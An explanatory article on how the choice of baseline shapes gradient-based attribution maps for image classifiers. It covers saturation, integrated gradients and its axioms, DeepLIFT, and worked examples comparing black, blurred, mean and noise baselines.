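# Baselines and Ground-Truth Image Sets for Gradient-Based Attribution

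## What an attribution map claims and why it needs a reference point

Attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, they give each pixel a score for how much it contributed to the output. The scores, arranged in the shape of the image, form an *attribution map*, usually displayed as a heatmap. Developers use these maps to look for faults, for example to check whether a boat classifier is responding to the water around the boats. Many gradient-based methods compute the scores by comparing the image with a second input, the *baseline*, often a black image. Changing the baseline changes the map, even though the model, the image and the prediction stay the same.

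### From pixels to scores to a map

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* represents a classifier as a function S that takes an image's pixel values x and returns a score for each of C classes, S(x) = [S₁(x), …, S_C(x)]. The prediction is the class with the highest score. The standard task built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes. An attribution map is computed for a single class score, so maps for "goldfinch" and "killer whale" from the same photograph can look quite different.

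The simplest gradient-based map goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which starts from a linear model. If the score for class c is w₁x₁ + … + w_nx_n + b, the size of the weight w_i shows how much pixel i matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel, which together form the gradient. One backward pass computes them all. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still defines a saliency map as the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel.

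A large derivative at a pixel means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The derivative measures the score's sensitivity to the pixel, which is easy to mistake for the pixel's contribution to the score.

### Saturation

One variable is enough to separate the two. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

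where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. At x = 0 the ReLU returns 1, so f is 0. Between 0 and 1 the function climbs in a straight line. From x = 1 onwards the ReLU returns 0 and f stays at 1. At x = 2, then, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. A gradient map would give x no credit at all, even though x is the only input there is and its rise from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1.

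This flattening is called *saturation*. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a harder example with two inputs. The output is the sum of the inputs, capped at 1, and both inputs equal 1. Both derivatives are zero, so the gradient misses the inputs' contribution. Deleting one feature at a time and measuring the change in the score misses it too, because either input alone keeps the output at 1. Only a comparison with the state in which both inputs are 0 reveals the contribution.

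Large image networks saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gradually blended a baseline into a photograph and tracked the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier. The score for the correct class rose early in the blend, then barely changed as the image approached the full photograph. We would expect this of a good classifier, since a slightly brighter photograph of a goldfinch still shows a goldfinch. But it means that the gradient at the full photograph is a poor record of how the score got so high.

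### Crediting a cause means comparing with its absence

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the baseline by appealing to how people assign blame, which is by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the cause. They therefore defined an attribution as a list of numbers giving each feature's contribution to the prediction at an input x, relative to a baseline input x′. Their method, integrated gradients, sums gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the image, and its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline.

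Under that last property, the attribution to x in the one-variable example is easy to calculate, and it changes with the baseline even though the function and the input stay the same. With the baseline at 0, the outputs differ by 1 and x receives all of it. With the baseline at 0.5, x receives 0.5. With the baseline at 1, the outputs are equal and x receives nothing.

Sarpong and Commey's (2026) mathematical survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, shows that changing the baseline can also shift credit between features. Their example is the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input a credit of one half, because neither input changes the output without the other. Against (1, 0), only the second input differs from its reference value, so it gets the full credit of 1. Sarpong and Commey treat both attributions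 as valid because each measures the change from a different baseline. An attribution map printed without its baseline is in this sense incomplete. Shrikumar and colleagues advise anyone choosing a reference to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

Plain gradients use no baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this a limitation because a gradient describes the function only at the given input, not how the output behaves over a range. *Saliency Maps* gives a less critical account, in which the two kinds of map show different things. A gradient-only map shows whether changing a pixel would change the score, while a map with a reference image divides the difference between two scores among the pixels. This account seems right, as long as nobody mistakes the first kind of map for the second.

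Some methods also have an implicit baseline. A popular way to turn sensitivity into something like contribution is to multiply each pixel's gradient by its value. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that this amounts to a comparison with an input of all zeros. The comparison is rough because it extends the slope at the image all the way back to zero. They illustrate this with a unit that outputs 0 until its input passes 10 and then rises. When the input is just above 10, the output is close to 0, yet gradient times input assigns slightly more than 10 to the input and about −10 to the unit's bias.

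### Pixels have no "off" state

A baseline is supposed to represent *missingness*, the absence of a feature. Missingness is easy to define in cooperative game theory, from which integrated gradients descends, because a player is either in the coalition or out of it. It is almost as easy in text, because one can delete a word and still have a sentence. Images are harder because a pixel always has some value. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that a convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels and cannot skip missing ones. Something must stand in for them, usually black, noise or blur.

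The value used to represent missing information can carry meaning of its own. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so a model that has learned the danger of low values will treat zero as dangerous rather than as "no information". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point about images, where black pixels may be the paint of a car and grey pixels the wall of a house.

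Jain and colleagues measured how badly a stand-in for missing pixels can distort a network's predictions. They covered parts of ImageNet photographs with black patches of 16 by 16 pixels and ran the photographs through ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. The network responded to the mask, and its predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes that resemble a photograph full of black squares, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predicted class changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant patches first, and with a quarter of the image covered, the predictions had largely lost any relation to its content.

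Vision transformers are the one exception. They process an image as a set of patches, each labelled with its position, so one can drop a patch without putting anything in its place. In the same experiments, a small vision transformer that lost patches this way mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related class. This helps anyone who wants to delete regions. It probably helps less with methods that follow gradients from a baseline to the image, because each patch is either present or absent, which leaves no intermediate images at which to take a gradient.

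### One word for several things

The literature uses "baseline" for more than the reference input. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), for example, compares its new method with five "standard baselines", meaning established attribution methods; adds a "random attribution baseline", meaning a map of random scores; and runs integrated gradients with a "zero baseline", meaning a reference input. In the title of *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the word refers to the value that replaces deleted pixels in an evaluation metric. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also uses it in that sense, in an evaluation setting named "perturb_baseline", which the experimenters set to 0. They had rescaled pixels to run from −1 to 1, so this 0 is mid-grey rather than the black it would be on a scale from 0 to 255.

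A claim that "the result depends on the baseline" could therefore mean that the map changed, that the test changed, or that the competition did. Separate terms prevent this:

- A *baseline* is the reference input against which an attribution method compares the image. It enters the computation of the map.
- A *removal value* is what replaces a pixel when an evaluation deletes it. It comes into play only once the map exists, and it can distort the verdict on a map without altering the map.
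- A *verified image set* is a collection of images whose labels, decisive evidence and effect on the model someone has checked, so that researchers can judge maps against it.
- A *control map* is a trivial map, such as random scores, a blank image or the output of an edge detector, that a useful method should beat.

### Right about the data or right about the model

Judging an attribution map requires some idea of the correct answer, or ground truth, and there are two competing definitions of it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influenced the model's output, whether or not the model learned the right relationship.

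*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses an altered set of handwritten digits to separate what a network relies on from what a person would look at. The strokes of each digit still determine its label, but the experimenters also set the brightness of a patch in the top left corner according to the label, so the corner alone identifies the digit. A network trained on these images scored above 99 per cent, and removing the patch from the test images confirmed that it relied heavily on the corner. An attribution method that averages over baselines from the training data highlighted the corner, while an edge detector clearly traced the digit.

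The edge detector scores best by the first standard. But its output doesn't depend on the network at all, so a test on which it can score best does not measure whether a map explains the model. This is the main reason why only the second kind of ground truth can judge an attribution method. The other reason is that the first kind can't distinguish a faulty map from a faulty network. Suppose a map of a boat photograph highlights the water. If the network relies on water, the map is correct and the fault is in the network; otherwise the map is wrong. Comparing the map with the boat's outline counts both cases as the same error. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated a model's errors from an attribution method's errors, so they turned to axioms.

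Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that fidelity to the model is not enough. People want attributions for finding faulty data, making discoveries or choosing interventions, and they argue that a map of the model's function alone serves none of these reliably. Their simplest example has a target Y, a nuisance X₂ unrelated to Y, and a measurement X₁ = Y − X₂. The best linear model adds X₁ and X₂ and recovers Y exactly. It gives X₂ as much weight as X₁, although X₂ carries no information about Y and only cancels the noise in X₁. In photographs, lighting could be such a nuisance. A map that highlights the lit background would then be correct about the model, but a viewer would be wrong to conclude from it that the background indicates the class.

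In this example, whether the model "uses" X₂ depends on how X₂ changes. If X₂ changes in the world, X₁ shifts to compensate and the model's output stays the same, but if someone edits X₂ in the model's input and holds X₁ fixed, the output changes. Attribution methods deal with the second kind of change, so they should be judged by that sense of "use". Haufe and colleagues are right that users tend to draw more conclusions from a correct map than it supports, but this is an objection to those conclusions, not to the map.

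Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, similarly find that the best method depends on the purpose, this time with tabular data. They compared two versions of Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing credit. The version that credits only features the model uses was far better at identifying changes that lowered rejected loan applicants' predicted risk of default. The version that spreads credit across correlated features was better at recovering 40 causal genes among 1,000, because the particular model was of no interest in that task. They conclude that most explanation tasks call for explaining the model.

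It is hard to tell whether an attribution map shows what the model used. *Saliency Maps* presents three different maps for an image of an octopus that a network labelled an eel with 70 per cent confidence, and states that nobody can say which map is right. Plausibility to a human viewer is a weak guide. In the controlled experiments of *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), more plausible maps did not imply that a model relied less on a shortcut. There are also formal measures of *faithfulness*, the agreement between a map and what the model used, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that published measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

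Direct intervention seems more solid, but it has two problems. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of a part of the image as the drop in the model's output when that part is removed. This definition requires a decision about what counts as removal. Also, in the capped sum of Shrikumar and colleagues, removing either input alone leaves the output unchanged, so each would have a true importance of zero. Synthetic images with planted evidence avoid the first problem because their makers can render the same scene without that part. For ordinary photographs, it remains unclear both how the choice of baseline affects the map and how anyone could know that the map is right.

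## How integrated gradients uses the baseline

Integrated gradients (IG) uses the baseline twice. It collects gradients along a line that starts at the baseline, and at the end it subtracts the baseline value from each pixel. Both uses affect the map, and on small functions the effect is easy to follow by hand.

### The computation

Sundararajan and colleagues start with a model F that returns one score, an image x and a baseline x′ of the same size. The computation has five steps:

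1. Choose the baseline, for example a black image.
2. Blend it into the image in m equal steps. The k-th blend is x′ + (k/m)(x − x′). With a black baseline and 50 steps, the blends are the photograph at 2 per cent of its brightness, at 4 per cent, and so on up to the photograph itself.
3. For each blend, compute the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel.
4. Average each pixel's gradients over the m blends.
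5. Multiply each average by x_i − x′_i, the difference between the pixel's value in the image and in the baseline.

As a formula, this is

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ_{k=1…m} ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂x_i.

As m grows, the sum approaches the integral that defines the method:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image.

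Averaging gradients between the baseline and the input can give a nonzero attribution even when the gradient at the input is 0. For example, the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a gradient of 0 at x = 2. With a baseline of 0 and ten steps, four of the ten blends (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) lie on the sloping part, where the gradient is 1. The average gradient is therefore 0.4, and the attribution is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With 100 steps the attribution is 0.98, and the exact integral gives 1, which is the full increase in the output from x = 0 to x = 2.

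Each small step along the line from the baseline x′ to the image x changes every pixel slightly, and the score changes by the sum of each pixel's slope times its change. IG adds up these products separately for each pixel. The pixels' totals sum to the full change in the score, F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*.

### How many steps the sum needs

Completeness also provides a check on the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding up the attributions, comparing the total with F(x) − F(x′), and using more steps if the two differ. In their experience, 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent.

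The number of steps needed depends on the model. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measured convergence on handwritten 3s against a black baseline and found that the error in the total was below 1 per cent at 8 steps, the lowest setting. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system, and they put this down to its strong nonlinearity. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for three families of language models and 1,000 for a fourth, Qwen, which converged more slowly.

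Attributions can add up to the correct total and still be individually wrong, because their errors can cancel. For example, let f = x₁² − x₂², with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 0 at both points, so the attributions should add up to 0. A single step gives 2 and −2, which passes this check, but the exact attributions are 1 and −1. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026), a study of biological models, therefore adds a stricter test, doubling the number of points until the attributions themselves change by no more than about 0.1%. These errors matter when people use an attribution map to rank features. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn that too few steps can alter the values that determine which features rank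 highest. They avoid the problem by building networks entirely from polynomials, for which a fixed number of points gives the exact integral.

Adding steps brings the sum closer to the integral for whichever baseline the user chose. The totals will eventually agree even for a bad baseline, so their agreement doesn't show that the baseline is a good one.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG from properties that any attribution method should have:

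- *Sensitivity*: if the image and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A companion axiom, often called *dummy*, gives zero to any feature that the function does not depend on.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that return the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they are built inside.
- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).
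- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as the saturating function shows. IG satisfies the whole list, and other path methods satisfy most of it. A *path method* adds up gradients along any route from the baseline to the image, straight or not. The route changes how the credit is split among the inputs but not the total. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show this with the product x₁x₂ on the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If the route is drawn in the unit square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the credit to x₁ is the area under the route and the credit to x₂ is the area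 above it. The straight line gives each input half the credit. A route that raises x₁ first and then x₂ has no area under it, so x₂ gets all the credit.

### What the uniqueness results prove

The 2017 paper claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Later work found both uniqueness claims false as stated, although both can be corrected.

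The claim about path methods was based on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a joint project. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the theorem assumes costs never fall when demand rises, whereas a classifier's score can fall when a pixel gets brighter. Without that assumption, the axioms also allow paths that double back, which the theorem had excluded. Lundstrom and colleagues restored the result by adding an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*: if the function never decreases on the way from baseline to input, no feature gets a negative attribution. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are weighted averages of path methods whose paths never double back.

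The claim about symmetry fails because the axiom covers only pairs of features with equal baseline values and equal input values. Lerma and Lucas constructed a rule that takes the straight line in those cases and a curve in the others, so it preserves symmetry without being IG. They call the counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that, among path methods whose paths never double back, only IG satisfies both symmetry and *affine scale invariance*. The second property requires attributions to stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Another of the paper's results is based on how a method should divide credit for simple products. For (x₁ − x′₁)¹⁰⁰(x₂ − x′₂), IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit, in proportion to the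 exponents, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature half.

The original proof of completeness also has a gap. It assumes that the function has a gradient almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas note that the function needs one almost everywhere along the path from the baseline to the input. For example, max(x₁, x₂), a building block of many image networks, has no partial derivatives where x₁ and x₂ are equal, so IG is undefined for the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). If the baseline is (0.01, 0) instead, x₁ is larger until the path reaches (1, 1), so it gets all the credit. If the baseline is (0, 0.01), x₂ gets all the credit. This case is extreme, but it shows that a barely visible change to the baseline can reverse an attribution map.

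These theorems are good reasons to prefer IG to other ways of dividing a given difference, but they don't help in choosing the baseline that determines the difference. Every axiom takes the baseline as given, and the proofs work for any x′ in the input space, so IG satisfies the axioms whether the baseline is a black image or a photograph of a cat.

The axioms are also choices. The Shapley value, which averages each feature's effect on the output over all the orders in which features could switch from their baseline values to their actual ones, also satisfies the original axioms. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0), IG gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", but note that the Shapley value takes far more computation for images. *Causal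 Integrated Gradients* (2026) drops the dummy axiom so that a feature absent from the model can get credit for influencing one that is present. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist.

### Linear models

For a linear model F(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_nx_n + b, the gradient is the same everywhere. The average over the blends is then simply the weight, and the attribution is

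IG_i(x) = w_i(x_i − x′_i).

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) models an investor's capital after ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The second has the larger weight, so the next dollar should go there. With a baseline of zero, however, integrated gradients attributes $105,000 to the first investment and $10,000 to the second, because most of the final capital came from the first.

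Now suppose the investor compares this outcome with an equal split of the same money, $50,500 in each investment. The first investment's attribution is about $52,000 and the second's is −$495,000. Both comparisons are reasonable. The second investment helped compared with investing nothing, but putting so little into it hurt badly compared with an equal split.

Ancona and colleagues also prove that on linear models IG, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and two other common methods all give the same attributions if they share a zero baseline. The choice of baseline therefore affects attributions even when the choice among these methods doesn't. The formula shows that a feature equal to its baseline value gets zero attribution however large its weight, which is why IG with a black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution.

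### One product, four baselines

When features interact, the baseline also changes how integrated gradients divides credit among them. An example is f = x₁x₂ with input (2, 3), output 6 and baseline (a, b).

The slope of f with respect to x₁ is x₂. Along the straight line x₂ moves evenly from b to 3, so its average is (b + 3)/2. Multiplying by the change in x₁ gives

IG₁ = (2 − a)(3 + b)/2.

By the same argument, the average slope with respect to x₂ is (a + 2)/2, and

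IG₂ = (3 − b)(2 + a)/2.

Here are the results for four baselines at which the output is zero:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Each row adds up to 6, so each passes the completeness check, and each comes from a method that satisfies all the axioms. However, the attribution to x₁ is 6 in one row and 0 in another.

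Any baseline of the form (a, 0) has an output of 0 and gives x₁ a credit of 1.5(2 − a), which can take any value depending on a. At (4, 0), the credits are −3 and 9. A near-zero output at the baseline therefore ensures that the attributions add up to roughly the model's output for the image, but it doesn't determine how that total is divided among the features.

An image classifier could behave similarly. Suppose it gives "bicycle" a high score only when a picture contains both a frame and wheels. Pictures of a frame alone, wheels alone, and nothing at all might all score close to zero. IG would credit the wheels if the baseline were the frame alone, the frame if the baseline were the wheels alone, and both if the baseline were the blank picture.

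### Gradient, gradient times input and DeepLIFT

The plain gradient of the product at (2, 3) doesn't depend on a baseline, so it is (3, 2) in all four cases. It also doesn't divide the product's value, 6, between the two inputs.

*Gradient times input* gives (6, 6), which sums to 12, twice the output. Sarpong and Commey describe it as IG with a zero baseline and a single step. It overshoots here because the slope is steepest at the image. The shortcut is exact if the gradient stays constant along the line, as it does in linear models without a constant term and in ReLU networks without bias terms, where halving the image's brightness halves the score. Feng and colleagues cite a proof by Hesse and colleagues that one forward and one backward pass is enough to compute IG for such networks, but the result depends on the zero baseline.

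Gradient times input fixes the baseline at zero, and preprocessing determines which colour zero stands for. Rescaling the pixels can therefore change the map, even when the network is adjusted so that every prediction stays the same. IG avoids this as long as the user rescales the baseline along with the image.

*DeepLIFT*, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, uses an explicit baseline but avoids IG's many steps. It runs the baseline through the network and records each unit's activation, the *reference activation*. It then runs the image through the network. For each nonlinear unit, the basic version divides the change in output from baseline to image by the change in input. This ratio is a *discrete gradient*, the average slope between two points instead of the slope at one. DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios backwards through the network, as backpropagation does with gradients.

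Plain gradients fail and DeepLIFT succeeds on the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. A network can compute this as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The output changes half as much as the input, so DeepLIFT gives each network input a credit of one half.

The price of the shortcut is implementation invariance. The chain rule holds for true gradients but not, in general, for discrete ones, so the result depends on how the network splits its computation into units. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks as a counterexample:

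f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g return the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), that output is 1. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. In f, the value entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, but the output rises by only half as much, so DeepLIFT halves both credits. In g, the inner ReLU has already applied the threshold, and the outer ReLU passes on the full change. Two maps of the same prediction can therefore differ even when the image, baseline and function are identical.

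It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and IG agreed closely on most of the networks they tested. The exception was a text model that multiplies activations together, where DeepLIFT also lost completeness. For ordinary image networks of that period, DeepLIFT looks like a reasonable approximation to IG that needs much less compute, and it depends just as much on the choice of baseline.

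### The original criteria for a baseline

The axioms do not specify which baseline to use, so Sundararajan and colleagues added two practical criteria. The model's score at the baseline should be near zero, and the baseline should contain no signal.

The map is easier to read when the baseline's score, F(x′), is about 0, because the attributions then divide up the score of the image itself and the viewer doesn't have to consider the baseline. This criterion suits a probability spread over 1,000 classes but fits other outputs less well. In a two-class model that ends in a sigmoid, the neutral output is 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the raw scores that come before the final conversion into probabilities. Zero has no special meaning for those scores, because adding the same number to every class's raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

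Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to contain no signal, as well as have a near-zero score, so that what appears in the map comes only from the image. Someone could add a tiny, carefully designed perturbation to a photograph of a microscope so that the network gives it a score of zero for "elephant". It would then meet the score requirement as a baseline for a photograph of an elephant, but the differences x_i − x′_i would contain the microscope and the perturbation as well as the elephant, and so could the map.

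In the product example, this would rule out (2, 0), which already contains all of x₁, and leave (0, 0) as the natural choice. But this requires knowing that zero means "absent" for both inputs, which a user can't learn from the formula x₁x₂. A user can measure the score at a baseline, but has to judge whether the baseline lacks signal from what the inputs mean.

The two criteria together still allow more than one baseline image. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that random noise signifies the absence of objects as well as black does. They note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, but this concerns how the map looks rather than whether it is right. Nine years later, *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) still describes dependence on the baseline as the most notable practical limitation of IG.

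## How black, blurred, mean and noise baselines change the map

Many images meet Sundararajan and colleagues' criteria for a baseline, but people mostly choose a constant colour, a blurred copy of the photograph or random noise. Each represents a missing pixel differently, and each gives some pixels little or no credit regardless of how the network used them.

### Blindness to the baseline colour

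IG multiplies by x_i − x′_i, so any pixel that matches the baseline gets no credit. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the map made with a black baseline for a photograph of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale, although the network classified the photograph correctly. An interactive figure in the same article lets readers pick a baseline colour from a photograph, and pixels of that colour then vanish from the map, even where they belong to the main object.

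The rule applies to each colour channel separately. A pure red pixel contains no green or blue, so with a black baseline only its red channel can receive attribution. If a network recognises strawberries partly by their lack of green, attributions computed with a black baseline cannot show that the lack of green mattered.

Giving black pixels no credit is a fault only if black carries information. A baseline is meant to represent "nothing here", so if black means that in the image, it should get no credit. On a killer whale, though, black carries information because it is the colour of the animal.

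The credit that black pixels lose can go to their neighbours. Suppose a network detects an edge by subtracting a dark pixel from the bright pixel beside it, f = x₂ − x₁, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. IG gives all the credit to x₂ with a black baseline, all of it to x₁ with a white baseline, and half to each with a mid-grey baseline. All three baselines are flat images with no edge and an output of 0, so the original criteria don't distinguish between them. If a network relied on the whale's outline, a black baseline would mark the bright side of the outline and a white baseline the dark side.

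For a patient with a fatal blood-sugar reading of 0, an all-zeros baseline gives blood sugar no attribution, even though that reading explains the model's high-risk prediction. A healthy reading would be a better baseline. The blind spot would then move to patients with healthy readings, where it probably does less harm.

*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) makes a similar change for heart recordings. It uses a resting recording as the baseline, because no physiological state produces a recording of all zeros and cardiologists compare recordings with the heart at rest. If the baseline starts at a different point in the heartbeat from the recording, the mismatch produces gradients unrelated to the patient's condition, so the method shifts the baseline within one heartbeat until it best matches the recording.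 Photographs have no equivalent of a resting heart, so image researchers have looked for other ways to represent absence.

### The usual baselines on six pixels

A row of six greyscale pixels, three black (0) then three white (1), is enough to compare the common baselines. The last column of the table gives the factor x_i − x′_i. Each noise row shows one possible draw.

| Baseline | Its six pixels | Image minus baseline |
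|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| White | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Blur (average of three neighbours) | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1 | 0, 0, −0.33, 0.33, 0, 0 |
| Maximum distance | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Uniform noise | 0.7, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 | −0.7, −0.1, −0.4, 0.7, 0.1, 0.4 |
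| Gaussian noise around the image | 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.9, 1, 0.7 | −0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.3 |

A zero in the last column means that the pixel gets no credit, whatever the network does. Nonzero values don't determine the map on their own, because the average gradients also change with the baseline.

A *mean* baseline treats a missing pixel as an average one. Black and white pixels can earn credit, but pixels close to the average colour lose it. For ImageNet the average is a uniform grey, so an elephant or an overcast sky could receive too little credit. Sarpong and Commey point out that a mean image can be highly atypical even though it lies at or near the centre of the data. Similar concerns arise outside vision. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), researchers applied IG to Lorenz-63, a three-variable model of a chaotic system, with the average state as the baseline. All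 three variables received little importance when the system was near the centre of its range, as expected from the factor x_i − x′_i. The researchers also caution that the system may never reach its average state.

A *blurred* baseline represents absence as a loss of detail, which matches how people think of missing visual information. It comes from Fong and Vedaldi's work on deleting parts of images. Because blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, the image and the baseline differ greatly only where a pixel stands out from its neighbours. The map therefore emphasises edges and fine texture. The inside of an evenly coloured region gets almost no attribution, so a network that recognised an orange by its colour would appear to rely on the rim.

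The width of the blur matters too. After a light blur, the network may still recognise the object, which leaves only a small difference in output to distribute among the pixels. A very heavy blur reduces the image to nearly its average colour, so the baseline has the same blind spot as a mean baseline. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, observed a related bias in Blur IG, which follows a path from a blurred image to a sharp one. Its maps tended to trace the object's silhouette.

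The *maximum-distance* baseline is meant to remove colour blindness by replacing every channel value with the valid value furthest from it, which is always 0 or 1. Every difference is then at least half the full range, so no colour is invisible. However, the baseline is a harsh negative of the photograph, with its shapes still visible, so it no longer represents a lack of information. The path is also odd because, in the six-pixel example, the halfway blend is uniform grey, so IG follows the network's output as the shape disappears and then comes back.

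*Uniform noise* gives every pixel a random value, drawn uniformly from the valid range. It doesn't systematically reduce the attribution of any colour, but a pixel can get too little attribution if its baseline value happens to be close to its own. For a mid-grey pixel in a greyscale image, the chance that the two values are within 0.1 of each other is one in five. In the table, the first two pixels are both black, yet their factors are −0.7 and −0.1. These random differences leave speckles in the map, which move with each new draw. Averaging over many draws reduces the speckle, which is one motivation for expected gradients, a version of IG that averages over a baseline distribution.

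A paper that reports only "a Gaussian baseline" could mean either of two things. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds Gaussian noise to the photograph and clips the result to the valid range, so absence means uncertainty about each pixel's exact value. A little noise leaves the object recognisable, which causes the same problem as a light blur, and as more is added the baseline approaches uniform noise. Other researchers centre the noise on the average of the data, which erases the original input completely, as Šarčević and Frid (2026) did for brain recordings in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*.

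### The 2020 visual study

Much of this catalogue comes from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee published in 2020. They used Inception V4, which classifies more than 80 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, and displayed maps for four of those images. The maps show the absolute value of each pixel's attribution summed over its colour channels, so they don't show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. They capped the brightest 1 per cent of pixels so that a few extreme values wouldn't dominate.

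The pictures show the blind spots clearly, but they don't show which baseline is best. The researchers warned against choosing the map that best outlines the object, and four images are too few for a reliable comparison by eye.

The researchers ran a numerical test on 1,000 correctly classified images, deleting the highest-ranked pixels and recording how fast the score for the correct class fell. Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training images did better than most of the alternatives. Blur did equally well when pixels were deleted by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline may score better if it resembles whatever replaces the deleted pixels. A second test deleted a box around each map's centre of mass. All the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise, perhaps because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

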